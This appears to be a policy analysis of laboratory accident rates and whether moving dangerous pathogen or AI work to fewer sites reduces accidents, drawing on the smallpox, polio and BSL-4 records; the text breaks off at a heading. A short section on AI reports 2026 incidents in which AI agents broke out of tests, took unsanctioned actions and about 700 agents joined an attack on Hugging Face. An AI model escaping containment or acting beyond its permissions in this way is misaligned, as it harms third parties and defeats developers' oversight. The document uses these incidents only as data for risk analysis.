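An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a measure of how many chances there were for one to happen. A regulator can count exposures, in which a pathogen reached a worker or may have done so, infections, releases past a barrier, or losses, in which a vial is missing from the inventory. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures to all but the mildest pathogens. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) counted 1,058 exposed people between 2016 and 2024, of whom only 36 had a confirmed or suspected infection. The rate for these laboratories is therefore about thirty times as high when it is based on exposed people as when it is based on infections.

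Regulators also disagree about what counts as an accident. According to Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, US select-agent regulators do not count a spill inside a ventilated safety cabinet, because the worker was protected. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) does count such spills in the reports it collects on work with genetically engineered material. A repeated mistake could also be counted as one accident or as many. For example, a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, believing it had killed the bacteria.

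Accident rates can be calculated per laboratory, per worker or per hour of work. If one laboratory has ten workers and one accident a year, and another has a hundred workers and five accidents a year, the second has five times as many accidents but half as many per worker. Accidents per hour spent handling pathogens would be the best measure, since that is when most accidents can happen.

Hardly anyone publishes the hours worked in these laboratories, or even the number of workers. Regulators license laboratories and respond to incidents, so they keep records of licences and incidents. Tran, Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's surveillance system collects neither work hours nor the size of the workforce. Outsiders can't easily collect these figures in the United States, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not identify the laboratories involved in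 select-agent research, according to CIDRAP's *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents*.

### What the Canadian and US records show

Canada has one of the few national systems dedicated to tracking laboratory exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents in 2024, or 67.5 for every 1,000 licences. Regulators sort pathogens into four risk groups, with group 4 the deadliest. Only two of the 1,052 licences covered group 4, and neither holder reported an exposure to a group 4 pathogen.

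Calculating a separate rate for each risk group would be misleading. Group 3 pathogens appeared 27 times in the year's incidents, and there were only 71 group 3 licences, which gives 38 appearances per 100 licences, compared with 5 for group 2. But many exposures happen when a technician opens a culture on an ordinary bench without knowing that it contains something dangerous. Some of the group 3 exposures therefore probably took place in hospital laboratories with group 2 licences, and should not be counted against the group 3 licences.

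The rate also varies from year to year. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found 4.6 exposure incidents per 100 licences in 2017, 9.4 in 2018 and 3.7 in 2022. The agency added more detailed questions to its form in 2018, so changes in reporting may explain part of the variation. By 2024 the rate had risen to 6.8, which Tran, Gauthier and colleagues attribute partly to a return to normal work after the pandemic and perhaps to greater familiarity with the reporting system.

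According to the annual report for 2024 from the US regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, its 230 registered organisations had 8,902 people with approved access and reported 83 releases, or about 9 per 1,000 people. None led to an illness. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, so most of these were incidents like needle pricks and spills. This rate is weak evidence about BSL-4 laboratories, because only 8 of the 230 organisations were approved for work at that level and the program does not break releases down by level.

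A further 190 releases came from unregistered organisations, such as hospital laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. These releases accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Most known exposures to select agents in the United States therefore happen outside the laboratories designed to handle them.

A 2012 study by Henkel, Miller and Weyant covered an earlier period, 2004 to 2010. Infowarrior's *Hundreds of bioterror lab mishaps cloaked in secrecy*, a repost of a 2014 news article, lists the study's totals as 727 reported incidents, 11 infections and one specimen lost in over 3,400 shipments. That is about 1.6 infections a year. At that rate, about one year in five would have no infections by chance, so the absence of infections in 2024 is weak evidence that laboratories have become safer.

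The program also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since the program began in 2003. Tran, Abalos and colleagues mention an American researcher who died in 2009 of plague caught in a laboratory. The program's statement can still be accurate, because the researcher was working with a weakened strain that the select-agent rules exempt.

### The worldwide review

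Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) conducted the broadest survey, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched medical literature and online databases for published reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, including 109 from a single outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. The largest escape, from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes long-lasting fevers.

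Three of the infections (1%) involved group 4 pathogens, while 81% involved group 2. This could be because strict containment works or because, as Blacksell and colleagues point out, few people work with group 4 pathogens. They had no figures for how many people worked with either group, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also sorted the cases by pathogen, but a pathogen's risk group doesn't reliably show what type of laboratory the accident happened in. Two of the three group 4 infections appear to be cases of Crimean-Congo fever in Türkiye, where the disease circulates and ordinary hospital laboratories may receive infected blood. The only group 4 escape involved smallpox vials forgotten in a storeroom. A SARS infection in Taiwan in 2003 did happen in a BSL-4 laboratory, although SARS is not a group 4 virus.

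The results also don't show a trend. In *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a 2023 paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Ross and Harper note that earlier surveys had found nearly 4,000 infections up to 1976. But the researchers who ran those surveys also questioned laboratory staff directly, so they counted accidents that nobody had published. Ross and Harper think the 309 published infections are probably a tiny fraction of the real number.

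All these sources attribute most accidents to people's mistakes, although they define mistakes differently. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors and another 7% to needlesticks. Klotz attributes to human error 79% of the 749 incidents reported to the select-agent regulators between 2009 and 2015, and 67% of 128 incidents reported to the NIH. Of the occurrence types that Canadian laboratories cited from 2016 to 2022, 23% involved sharp objects, 23% faulty procedures and 5% equipment. Klotz argues that under-reporting should not distort such percentages much, because it reduces the number of mistakes and the total by similar proportions. That holds only if workers report their own mistakes as readily as equipment failures, and they have more reason to hide their mistakes.

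### Known infections in BSL-4 laboratories

No international body keeps a public list of BSL-4 infections. The table lists the known infections in BSL-4 laboratories or their equivalents since the late 1980s, and some serious exposures. Klotz describes the 1990 infection and the 2014 mix-up, and the other cases come from medical reports and press accounts. There may be other cases, especially from the Soviet period.

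| Year | Laboratory | Pathogen | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Vector institute, Siberia | Marburg | Needlestick | Died |
| 1990 | Vector institute, Siberia | Marburg | Worker handled stored serum as if it were harmless | Survived |
| 1996 | Defence ministry laboratory, Sergiyev Posad, Russia | Ebola | Needlestick, by most accounts | Died |
| 2003 | Military laboratory, Taiwan | SARS | Procedural lapse | Survived |
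| 2004 | US Army institute, Maryland | Ebola | Needlestick | No infection |
| 2004 | Vector institute, Siberia | Ebola | Needlestick | Died |
| 2009 | Bernhard Nocht Institute, Hamburg | Ebola | Needlestick | No infection |
| 2014 | CDC, Atlanta | Ebola | Staff swapped samples and sent live virus to a lower-level laboratory | No infection |

Three of the five infections came from needlesticks, two from procedural lapses, and none from an equipment fault. Klotz adds three occasions when staff failed to kill Ebola or Marburg virus before sending it from BSL-4 to a lower-level laboratory. With those included, there were five needlesticks and six procedural lapses in eleven events. The one equipment failure in Klotz's account is the 2007 escape of a livestock virus from a leaking drain at Pirbright in England.

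These shares are based on very few cases. They probably overstate the role of needles, because workers notice a needle prick at once but may never connect an illness from an inhaled virus with the laboratory. Still, all three deaths followed injuries in which a needle went through a glove, which airlocks and exhaust filters can't prevent.

Three of the five infections occurred at one institute, Vector. It may have done more of this work than other laboratories, or done it less carefully, but we can't tell which without figures for hours worked. Either way, an average over all BSL-4 laboratories may not describe any of them well. A government choosing a single site for dangerous work would need to know about that site in particular.

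### A worked rate, and what zero accidents can prove

According to Klotz, about 200 BSL-3 laboratories were registered with the select-agent regulators in each year from 2009 to 2015, for a total of about 1,400 laboratory-years. In that time, laboratories reported six infections from exposures that had gone unnoticed or unreported when they happened. That works out to 0.43% per laboratory per year, or one infection per laboratory every 233 years.

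With a count as small as six infections, chance could easily have produced three or ten instead. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur in a fixed period, is the usual way to allow for this. It gives a 95% range of 2.2 to 13.1 for the expected number of infections, or 0.16% to 0.93% a year.

The table shows two infections in BSL-4 laboratories worldwide between 2000 and 2021. Klotz counted 22 of these laboratories in 2019. If that was roughly the average number over those 22 years, there were about 484 laboratory-years, and the rate was 0.41% per laboratory per year, with a range of 0.05% to 1.5%.

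The two rates are almost identical, but this is partly luck, because the figures are consistent with BSL-4 laboratories being anywhere from several times safer to several times more dangerous than BSL-3 laboratories. The rates are also per laboratory, so they don't account for how many people worked in each or for how long. Klotz also judged the two levels comparable, but based this on a weaker comparison, between the six BSL-3 infections and two escapes from BSL-4 laboratories, one of which was the leak at Pirbright.

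The eight American organisations with BSL-4 approval reported no illnesses in 2024, but eight laboratory-years is too little data to show that infections are rare. When the count is zero, the highest rate consistent with the data, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here that is about 0.37 infections per site per year, or one at each site about every three years. The data do rule out very high rates. If each site averaged one infection a year, the chance of a year with none at any of them would be about 1 in 3,000.

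The eight organisations would need about 700 laboratory-years without an infection, which would take them 87 years, to show that their infection rate was below the 0.43% for BSL-3. Exposures are far more common than infections, so exposure data would allow the comparison sooner if regulators published them separately for BSL-4.

A count of zero accidents sometimes reflects only the reporting rules. Klotz obtained NIH incident reports for 2004 to 2017, and none came from BSL-4 laboratories. But laboratories had to report only accidents with genetically engineered material. During those years, the CDC mistakenly sent live Ebola virus out of BSL-4.

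### Accidents that nobody reports

An accident can go unrecorded because nobody notices it, or because the worker or the institution doesn't report it. Many infections begin with an event that nobody noticed at the time. Klotz describes 11 infections from the NIH reports, and the cause of eight is unknown. In Canada, the route of exposure was unknown for 31% of the people who became infected, compared with 10% of exposed people who did not.

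How often workers fail to report accidents is harder to measure. Manheim surveyed 60 biosafety officers, mostly in the United States, for *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*. Of these, 82% agreed that workers had reasons not to report accidents, including losing funding, losing their jobs and the trouble of filling in forms. One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps over 95% of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens. If this one person's guess were right, the true number of near misses would be more than twenty times the reported number, while counts of incidents with those pathogens would need little correction.

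Reports also do not usually leave the institution, according to 63% of the officers in Manheim's survey. The survey probably reached fewer than one in ten of the people eligible to answer. No respondent listed a BSL-4 laboratory, though seven left that question blank, including the only two with more than 100 people working at BSL-3. Manheim thinks some of them may have skipped it deliberately, because BSL-4 sites are so few that an anonymous answer could identify one.

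Gaps in US law mean that some laboratory accidents can go unreported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties outside the select-agent rules, and federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

Regulators have missed incidents even under the select-agent rules. In 2006 Texas A&M University failed to report infections among its laboratory workers to the CDC, as the law required, and the agency found out only the following year. Klotz also cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, of cases from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen before moving it. The select-agent regulators knew of 10 cases, and the investigators found another 11. The CDC requested the review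 in HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) because it was concerned that laboratories that report nothing for years might be under-reporting, and might pose more risk than those that report regularly.

Even fatal laboratory accidents can be hard to count. In 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at the Irkutsk anti-plague institute in Siberia died of pneumonia. Local news outlets reported that she had caught plague in a laboratory accident, but Russian officials denied it and attributed her death to "pneumonia of unknown origin", according to CBS News' *Russia plays down plague fears and denies lab accident* (2026).

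The officials said tests had found none of the microbes she worked with. But Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, found that a researcher from her institute with her surname and first initial had co-written a plague study published earlier that year. Officials had also monitored nearly 200 of her contacts before declaring them free of dangerous infections. The World Health Organization asked Russia to explain the monitoring and to respond to reports that a second employee had pneumonia.

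The public evidence does not settle whether this death was a laboratory infection, so anyone compiling a dataset would have to decide whether to include it. Blacksell and colleagues' method would be especially likely to miss a case like it, because they searched in English, Chinese and German but not Russian. Four of the five BSL-4 infections in the table happened in Russia or the Soviet Union.

### Comparable figures for AI

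The nearest AI equivalents are the counts that developers and testers released after the breakouts of 2026. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about 2 in 100,000. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in 100. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, but the gap doesn't measure relative carelessness, because the institute counted lesser offences and had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's total presumably includes many runs on machines that were properly cut off from the internet, where a break-in could not have happened. A fairer rate would divide by only the runs that had a live connection.

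The Poisson range is also unreliable here because it assumes that accidents are independent, and Anthropic's three incidents all arose from one misunderstanding. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one accident or 700. The anthrax shipments raise the same counting problem. Under-reporting affects AI too, since Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident.

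None of these figures gives accidents per site or per worker, so they can't show whether a company with one site does better than a company with five. AI developers could calculate a reliable accident rate more easily than laboratories can, because their computers can log every run, how long it lasted and what it could connect to. A laboratory would have to record how long each person spends handling a virus.

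## What happened when dangerous pathogens were moved to fewer sites

Smallpox is the closest thing to a test of site concentration. At least 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975, and only two have officially held it since the end of 1983. There has been no known laboratory infection since 1978. But this is weaker evidence for concentrating AI work than it looks. Most laboratories gave up the virus because they no longer needed it, so the amount of work fell along with the number of sites. The last outbreak also began in a laboratory that was hurrying to finish its experiments before it had to give up the virus.

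### From 75 laboratories to two

As smallpox disappeared during the World Health Organization (WHO) eradication campaign, laboratory stocks became the most likely source of new cases. In 1975 WHO asked governments and the directors of 823 laboratories who had the virus. Seventy-five laboratories did, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in the campaign's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. The true number was somewhat higher, because several directors who had said in good faith that they had none later found some. WHO asked most of the laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to Atlanta or Moscow, and 57 had done so by July 1977.

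| | 1975 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus | 75 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first figure comes from the survey, and the others are for the end of each year.

WHO could not force laboratories to give up their smallpox virus, but most laboratory directors had little reason to refuse. Many had kept the virus only to compare it with samples from patients, and there were no more natural cases after one in Somalia in October 1977. South Africa held out longest because its health officials feared they would be unable to diagnose a new case. They destroyed their stock in December 1983, after the virologist Keith Dumbell gave them copied fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot multiply. AI companies have more reason to refuse, because their business depends on their most capable models and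 they could not use a harmless part of a model instead.

### The Birmingham outbreak

Britain was early to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus. Nineteen told a government working party set up in late 1973 that they held it, and by July 1978 only three still did. One of the three was in the University of Birmingham's medical school. On August 11, 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above the laboratory, fell ill with smallpox. She died a month later. Her mother caught the disease and survived, and more than 300 people went into quarantine. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, killed himself during the outbreak.

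In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had "no doubt" that a strain used in the laboratory had infected Parker, but could not establish how. The virus may have travelled through a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls, or a colleague may have carried it to her on hands or clothes. The laboratory had no airlock or shower, and staff had handled live virus outside the safety cabinet. The university disputes much of this. Magistrates dismissed a prosecution against it, and the government's foreword to the report describes the route of infection as unexplained.

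The plan to reduce the number of sites probably contributed to the outbreak. WHO had decided to limit the virus to five centres, and in September 1977 it told Bedson that Birmingham would not be one of them. They agreed that the laboratory would stop smallpox work at the end of 1978. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains from a laboratory in London, and the pace and scale of the work increased, perhaps tenfold, as staff tried to finish in time. Shooter believed that one of those strains infected Parker.

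The deadline also became a reason not to improve the laboratory. Bedson told WHO in March 1978 that rebuilding to its standards would be "quite unjustified in view of our projected halt". WHO's inspectors visited in May and had "considerable reservations", but WHO let the work continue. Shooter thought the planned closure and the importance of the research to the eradication campaign had both influenced this decision. WHO did not tell the British health department about its inspectors' concerns, and the university learned of them only after Parker's diagnosis.

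Moving AI work to secure sites could create the same incentives. A company that had to transfer its training to a national facility by December might rush to finish its riskiest runs at the old site, and would have little reason to spend money protecting that site. A government could reduce this risk by stopping the most dangerous work when it announces the closure, or by enforcing full standards until the last day, neither of which WHO did.

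The outbreak also partly supports concentration. If WHO had closed the laboratory in 1977, Parker would almost certainly have lived. But another laboratory might have done the experiments, most likely the one at St Mary's Hospital in London, where Bedson hoped to do any later comparisons. Shooter judged St Mary's unsuitable for the long term because it was in a densely populated area.

### What has gone wrong since

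Official counts of smallpox laboratories leave out stocks that people have forgotten or do not disclose. In 1979, forgotten samples turned up in laboratories in California and Tanzania. In July 2014, scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration found six vials of smallpox dated February 1954 in a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that the virus in two of the vials grew when the CDC tested it.

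For three decades, while only two sites officially held smallpox virus, live virus was also sitting in an ordinary storage room. The Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014) reports that the six vials were among 327 in the same boxes, all sealed and intact, and that there was no evidence anyone had been exposed. A review panel examined how the vials had gone unnoticed for so long and found that neither agency had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*.

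Forgotten copies of model weights could be a larger problem than forgotten pathogen samples, because copying a file is easy and leaves the original in place. But a company can search its networks automatically, while someone looking for samples has to open a freezer and read the labels. Neither kind of search would find a copy or sample that someone had hidden.

One of the two official smallpox collections is at the CDC in Atlanta. Russia moved the other from Moscow to the Vector institute in Siberia, which WHO inspected and accepted in June 1995, according to the encyclopedia entry *Smallpox*. None of Vector's three known infections involved smallpox, but reducing the number of sites still put one of the last two collections in the institute with the worst known safety record. A government choosing a single AI site might also give more weight to politics and existing facilities than to safety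 records.

In September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repairs at Vector, starting a fire and burning a worker. Russian officials said that there was no biological material in the room and that nothing had escaped. A serious fire at either of the two sites would threaten half of the official collections.

WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to the CDC and seven to Vector since 2009, not all of them on schedule. Inspectors left Vector in February 2019, seven months before the explosion, and did not finish another inspection there until October 2023. The CDC has gone about three years between inspections three times. Inspectors usually come when the laboratory is shut and decontaminated, so they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach but don't see people working with live virus. They found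 nothing that needed immediate correction at the latest CDC inspection, in spring 2026, according to WHO (2026).

### How much of the improvement came from fewer sites

The two remaining smallpox laboratories have had a clean record since 1983, but that record is too short to show that they are safer than the ones they replaced. Investigators traced outbreaks in 1973 and 1978 to British laboratories, and Shooter thought that a 1966 outbreak, which affected 73 people, had probably begun in the Birmingham laboratory too. If about 75 laboratories held the virus until the cuts of the late 1970s, there were three escapes in roughly 900 laboratory-years, or one every 300. By the end of 2026, the two official sites will have operated for a combined 86 laboratory-years. At the old rate, we would expect about 0.3 escapes in that time and a 75% chance of none.

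This calculation is rough, partly because nobody knows how many laboratories held the virus in the 1960s. The old rate is also probably too low. All three escapes happened in Britain, where smallpox no longer occurred naturally, so a single case stood out. In India at that time, a laboratory infection would have looked like one more case among thousands. Reporting has since become much better. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the official history, describes 131 rumours of smallpox that reached WHO's headquarters between 1980 and 1986. None was true, so an escape in those years would probably have been noticed.

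Over the same years, laboratories became better at containing the virus. In the 1950s, virologists worked with it on open benches and relied on vaccination for protection. Two of them kept scabs from a patient in an envelope in a cupboard and tested one every year to see whether the virus had survived. In 1969, WHO recommended little more than a separate room and annual vaccination. Its 1977 standard included strict control of entry, sterilised air and waste, and sealed cabinets with built-in gloves.

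At the end of 1976, 141 countries were vaccinating against smallpox, and by the end of 1985 none were. Most people alive today have no protection, so an escape of the virus would be much more dangerous than in 1978, even if it is less likely.

The biggest change was probably that laboratories stopped working with the virus. Atlanta and Moscow did no research with live virus during the more than three years they took to build and test their new laboratories. Since then, both have mainly stored it and have done research only under WHO's oversight. A sealed vial in a freezer is much less likely to infect anyone than a culture on a bench. Destroying a stock removes its danger completely, which moving it to Atlanta does not.

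WHO's total of 57 laboratories combines those that destroyed their virus with those that sent it away, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Nobody tried moving all the experiments of 75 laboratories into two buildings and continuing them there. If they had, workers would have handled as many cultures as before and had about as many chances to make a mistake, unless the new buildings or procedures were better. Most proposals for secure AI sites assume that the work will continue, and some would increase it. The closest case in the smallpox record is Britain between 1973 and 1978, when the number of laboratories fell sharply but the work in one of them grew, and that laboratory had the outbreak. A single case is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that closing sites is enough.

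### Rinderpest and polio

The number of sites holding rinderpest fell much as it had for smallpox. When governments declared this cattle plague eradicated in 2011, dozens of laboratories still had the virus. The international agencies for food and animal health asked them to destroy it or send it to a handful of approved sites. The Pirbright Institute in England destroyed its main collection in 2019, after recording the genetic sequences. The virus is not known to have escaped since eradication, but laboratories have also done very little work from which it could escape.

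Polio is a better comparison for AI, because people still need the virus. Manufacturers grow live poliovirus in large quantities and kill it to make vaccine. Under WHO's global containment plan, laboratories that don't need their stocks of eradicated strains are supposed to destroy them, and the rest have to meet strict standards. Dozens of facilities have asked to keep the virus.

Some of the facilities that do essential work have had accidents. In 2014, shortly before the current plan took effect, a vaccine plant in Belgium released 45 litres of concentrated live poliovirus into the sewage system. In 2017 a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant infected a worker. In 2022 health officials traced virus found in routine sewage tests near another Dutch facility to an employee who was infected without knowing it. No one is known to have become ill, probably largely because of vaccination.

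The plants would have needed the virus anyway, so these accidents don't show that concentration made polio work more dangerous, but they do show the limits of closing the easiest sites. Removing a few old samples from a hospital freezer reduces the number of sites by one but has almost no effect on the amount of virus that people handle. Similarly, a government could close many small AI laboratories and leave nearly all frontier training where it was.

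### The expansion after 2001

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States paid for many more high-containment laboratories. According to the National Research Council's *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, six American organisations were running eight BSL-4 laboratories by 2011, and six more laboratories were planned or under construction, one of them to replace an existing laboratory. The number of organisations approved for BSL-4 work had risen to eight by 2024.

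The number of BSL-3 laboratories is much less certain. The National Research Council used the 1,495 laboratories registered for select agents in 2010 as a rough guide, though some worked at lower levels and many BSL-3 laboratories did not have to register. Klotz's figure for the same period is much lower, about 200 a year, perhaps because it counts whole institutions rather than the separate laboratories within them. An accident rate per laboratory could therefore be seven times higher with Klotz's count than with the larger one.

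In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigated the expansion for its report *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*. It asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked the total number of these laboratories. None was responsible for doing so, and so none was responsible for assessing the combined risk. Two years later, GAO found that no agency was responsible for deciding how many laboratories the country needed. Each agency built what suited its own programme, and private institutions needed no general permission to build.

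A rise in reported accidents during the American expansion would not show that the number of sites was the cause, even though more laboratories could reasonably be expected to have more accidents. The amount of research also grew, and new laws required laboratories to report more. As in the smallpox case, the number of sites and the amount of work changed together, and nobody can separate their effects without records of the hours worked at each site.

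Other countries have also been building BSL-4 laboratories. Global BioLabs, a research project that maps them, counted 51 in operation in 2023 and another 18 planned or under construction, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication. Of those in operation, 24 were in Europe, 12 in North America, 9 in Asia, 4 in Oceania and 2 in Africa. The total had roughly doubled since 2013. This suggests that Klotz's count of 22 in 2019 was too low, which would make the BSL-4 infection rate calculated from it somewhat too high.

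About 80% of the 51 laboratories were in urban areas, despite Shooter's advice about St Mary's. Of the 27 countries Global BioLabs assessed, only 7 had safety and security policies that it rated as good. Filippa Lentzos, one of the project's leaders, was particularly worried that countries building their first BSL-4 laboratory were among those with the lowest scores. Smallpox has remained at two official sites, but BSL-4 work as a whole has spread to more places.

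### The risks of moving and clearing out

Moving dangerous material to fewer sites means packing it up, transporting it and clearing the buildings it leaves. The smallpox transfers seem to have gone well. The London stock went to the Porton Down laboratory in southern England in 1978 and then to Atlanta in 1982. Japan, the Netherlands and the US Army also sent their virus to Atlanta. None of these shipments caused a known infection.

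US regulators recorded one lost specimen in over 3,400 shipments of select agents between 2004 and 2010. If all 57 laboratories that gave up smallpox by July 1977 had made one shipment each at that level of reliability, the chance of losing any would have been less than 2%. A package can also arrive safely but contain the wrong thing. In 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times, the CDC was involved in a shipment of disease-causing *Brucella* that people had mistaken for a vaccine strain.

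Clearing a building can also reduce risk. The FDA's staff found the 1954 smallpox vials because they were emptying their laboratory for a move (Bernard, *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*). So a site that is closing needs enough time and staff to check everything it holds, but Birmingham's staff spent their laboratory's last months on extra experiments.

The sale of used equipment is a smaller concern. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* describes a GAO report that found two federal departments had sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment between 2022 and 2025. Nine were subject to export controls, and GAO's investigators used false identities to obtain four items that experts considered risky. GAO worried that someone might use such equipment to make a weapon. It did not report that any of it was contaminated, and it thought the departments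 had overlooked misuse partly because they were focused on decontamination. The report therefore provides little evidence about accidents, but it shows that closing a laboratory can create security problems even when the cleaning has gone well.

Moving model weights would be easier than moving a virus, because AI developers can encrypt the weights first, making a lost drive useless to whoever finds it. Clearing the old site would be harder, because copies of the weights may remain on servers, in backups and on discarded drives even when a company believes it has deleted them.

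## How to calculate the effect of fewer sites

Moving dangerous work to fewer sites removes the accidents that come from running each extra site, but not the ones that come from the work itself. The gain depends on which kind is more common, and nobody has measured that for biology laboratories or for AI. Because the smallpox record doesn't separate the two kinds, this section uses a simple model that does, to show when one site would be safer than six.

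### A model with two kinds of accident

Suppose *N* sites do the same kind of dangerous work. Some accidents happen just because a site exists: a fire breaks out, someone sets up a firewall wrongly, or nobody checks an old freezer. Let *a* be the expected number of these accidents per site per year. Other accidents happen in the course of the work, as when a needle goes through a glove or an AI agent breaks out of a test. Let *W* be the total amount of work in a year and *b* the expected number of accidents per unit of work. The work then adds *bW* accidents a year, wherever people do it, and the yearly total is:

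*Na* + *bW*

If accidents are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of at least one in *T* years:

1 − exp(−*T*(*Na* + *bW*))

Going from *N* sites to one removes (*N* − 1)*a* from the yearly total and leaves *bW* as it was.

In an invented example, six sites each have a fixed rate of 0.01 accidents a year, and the work adds 0.06 a year in all. The total is 0.12 accidents a year, which gives a 70% chance of at least one in ten years. If all the work moves to one site and the other five close, the total falls by 42% to 0.07 a year, and the ten-year chance falls to 50%.

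Over 50 years, the six sites would have an average of six accidents and the single site would have 3.5, but the chance of at least one accident would be above 95% in both cases. The expected number of accidents is therefore the better measure over long periods, except for work that could cause an accident so bad that one is too many. At these rates, neither arrangement would be acceptable for such work.

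The gain depends heavily on how the total splits between the two kinds of accident. The numbers in this table are also invented. In each row, the six sites together have 0.12 accidents a year.

| Fixed rate per site (*a*) | Rate from the work (*bW*) | Total at one site | Chance of an accident there in ten years | Fall in expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 68% | 4% |
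| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 22% | 79% |

To tell which row applies, a regulator would need accident counts and workloads for sites of different sizes, not just the total. If a site that does twice the work has twice the accidents, nearly all the risk comes from the work, and concentration will achieve little. If it has about the same number, most of the risk is fixed per site. The BSL-3 and BSL-4 infection rates don't help, because they are averages per laboratory that combine both kinds of risk.

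The AI incidents of 2026 are also inconclusive. Nearly all happened during tests, which suggests the number of tests matters more than the number of sites. But the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents is closer to a fixed fault, because one correct set-up would have protected every run that used it.

### What would cancel the gain

In the invented example, the single site loses its advantage if its work-related rate rises by a factor of about 1.8, from 0.06 to 0.11. The general formula for this break-even factor is 1 + (*N* − 1)*a*/*bW*. The work-related rate is *bW*, so it could rise because the site is crowded or badly run, which increases *b*, or because the site does more work, which increases *W*. The extra experiments in the Foundation for American Innovation's plan could therefore cancel the gain even if each one were as safe as before.

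The gain also disappears if an accident at the single site does about 1.7 times as much harm as one at a smaller site (0.12 divided by 0.07). If the work-related rate also rises by 30%, an accident at the single site has to be only about 1.4 times as harmful to cancel the gain.

Whether an accident does more harm at a bigger site depends on what gets out. One infected worker can start an outbreak, and a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the size of the site hardly matters for those accidents. Size matters a great deal when AI agents take over an internal network, because a larger site has more systems behind the same boundary. If harm grew with only the square root of the amount of work on site, an accident at a single site would be about 2.4 times as harmful as one at any of six equal sites, and six sites would be the better choice.

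Most proposals also count on the new site being better built than the old ones, but the same improvements might be possible without moving. If the six existing sites halved both of their rates, they would have 0.06 accidents a year in total, slightly fewer than a single site with no improvements. A single site with both rates halved would have 0.035. A supporter of concentration should therefore compare the new site with improved versions of the existing ones.

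The choice of site can matter more than the number of sites. Suppose one of the six sites is careless and has five times as many accidents per unit of work as each of the others. The total can still be 0.12 accidents a year. Moving all the work to one of the careful sites would cut that to 0.046, while moving it all to the careless one would raise it to 0.19. The choice of Vector for one of the two smallpox collections suggests that governments could pick a careless site.

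### Accidents that share a cause

The model assumes that accidents are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, violates that assumption and usually makes the answer too optimistic.

Suppose a pathogen or an AI agent has to get past two barriers, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each barrier's failures instead come from something that disables both, such as a power cut or a stolen administrator password, both fail about one time in 1,000. Adding a third barrier that depends on the same power supply or password helps very little.

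A single cause can produce accidents at separate sites too. If six data centres run the same flawed security software, an attacker who finds the flaw can enter all six in a week. Suppose that half of each site's fixed rate in the invented example comes from faults that strike every site at once. The expected number of accidents is still 0.12 a year, but some now happen together, so the chance of at least one in ten years drops from 70% to 61%. The single site's chance is still 50%, so anyone who cares mainly about avoiding a first accident gains less from concentration than in the basic model.

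Six sites with different designs are more valuable than the formula implies, because if a regulator has to close one after an accident, the other five can keep working. If there were only one site, closing it would stop all the work in the country, so its managers and the officials above them would have strong reasons to keep it open.

### How far apart two estimates can be

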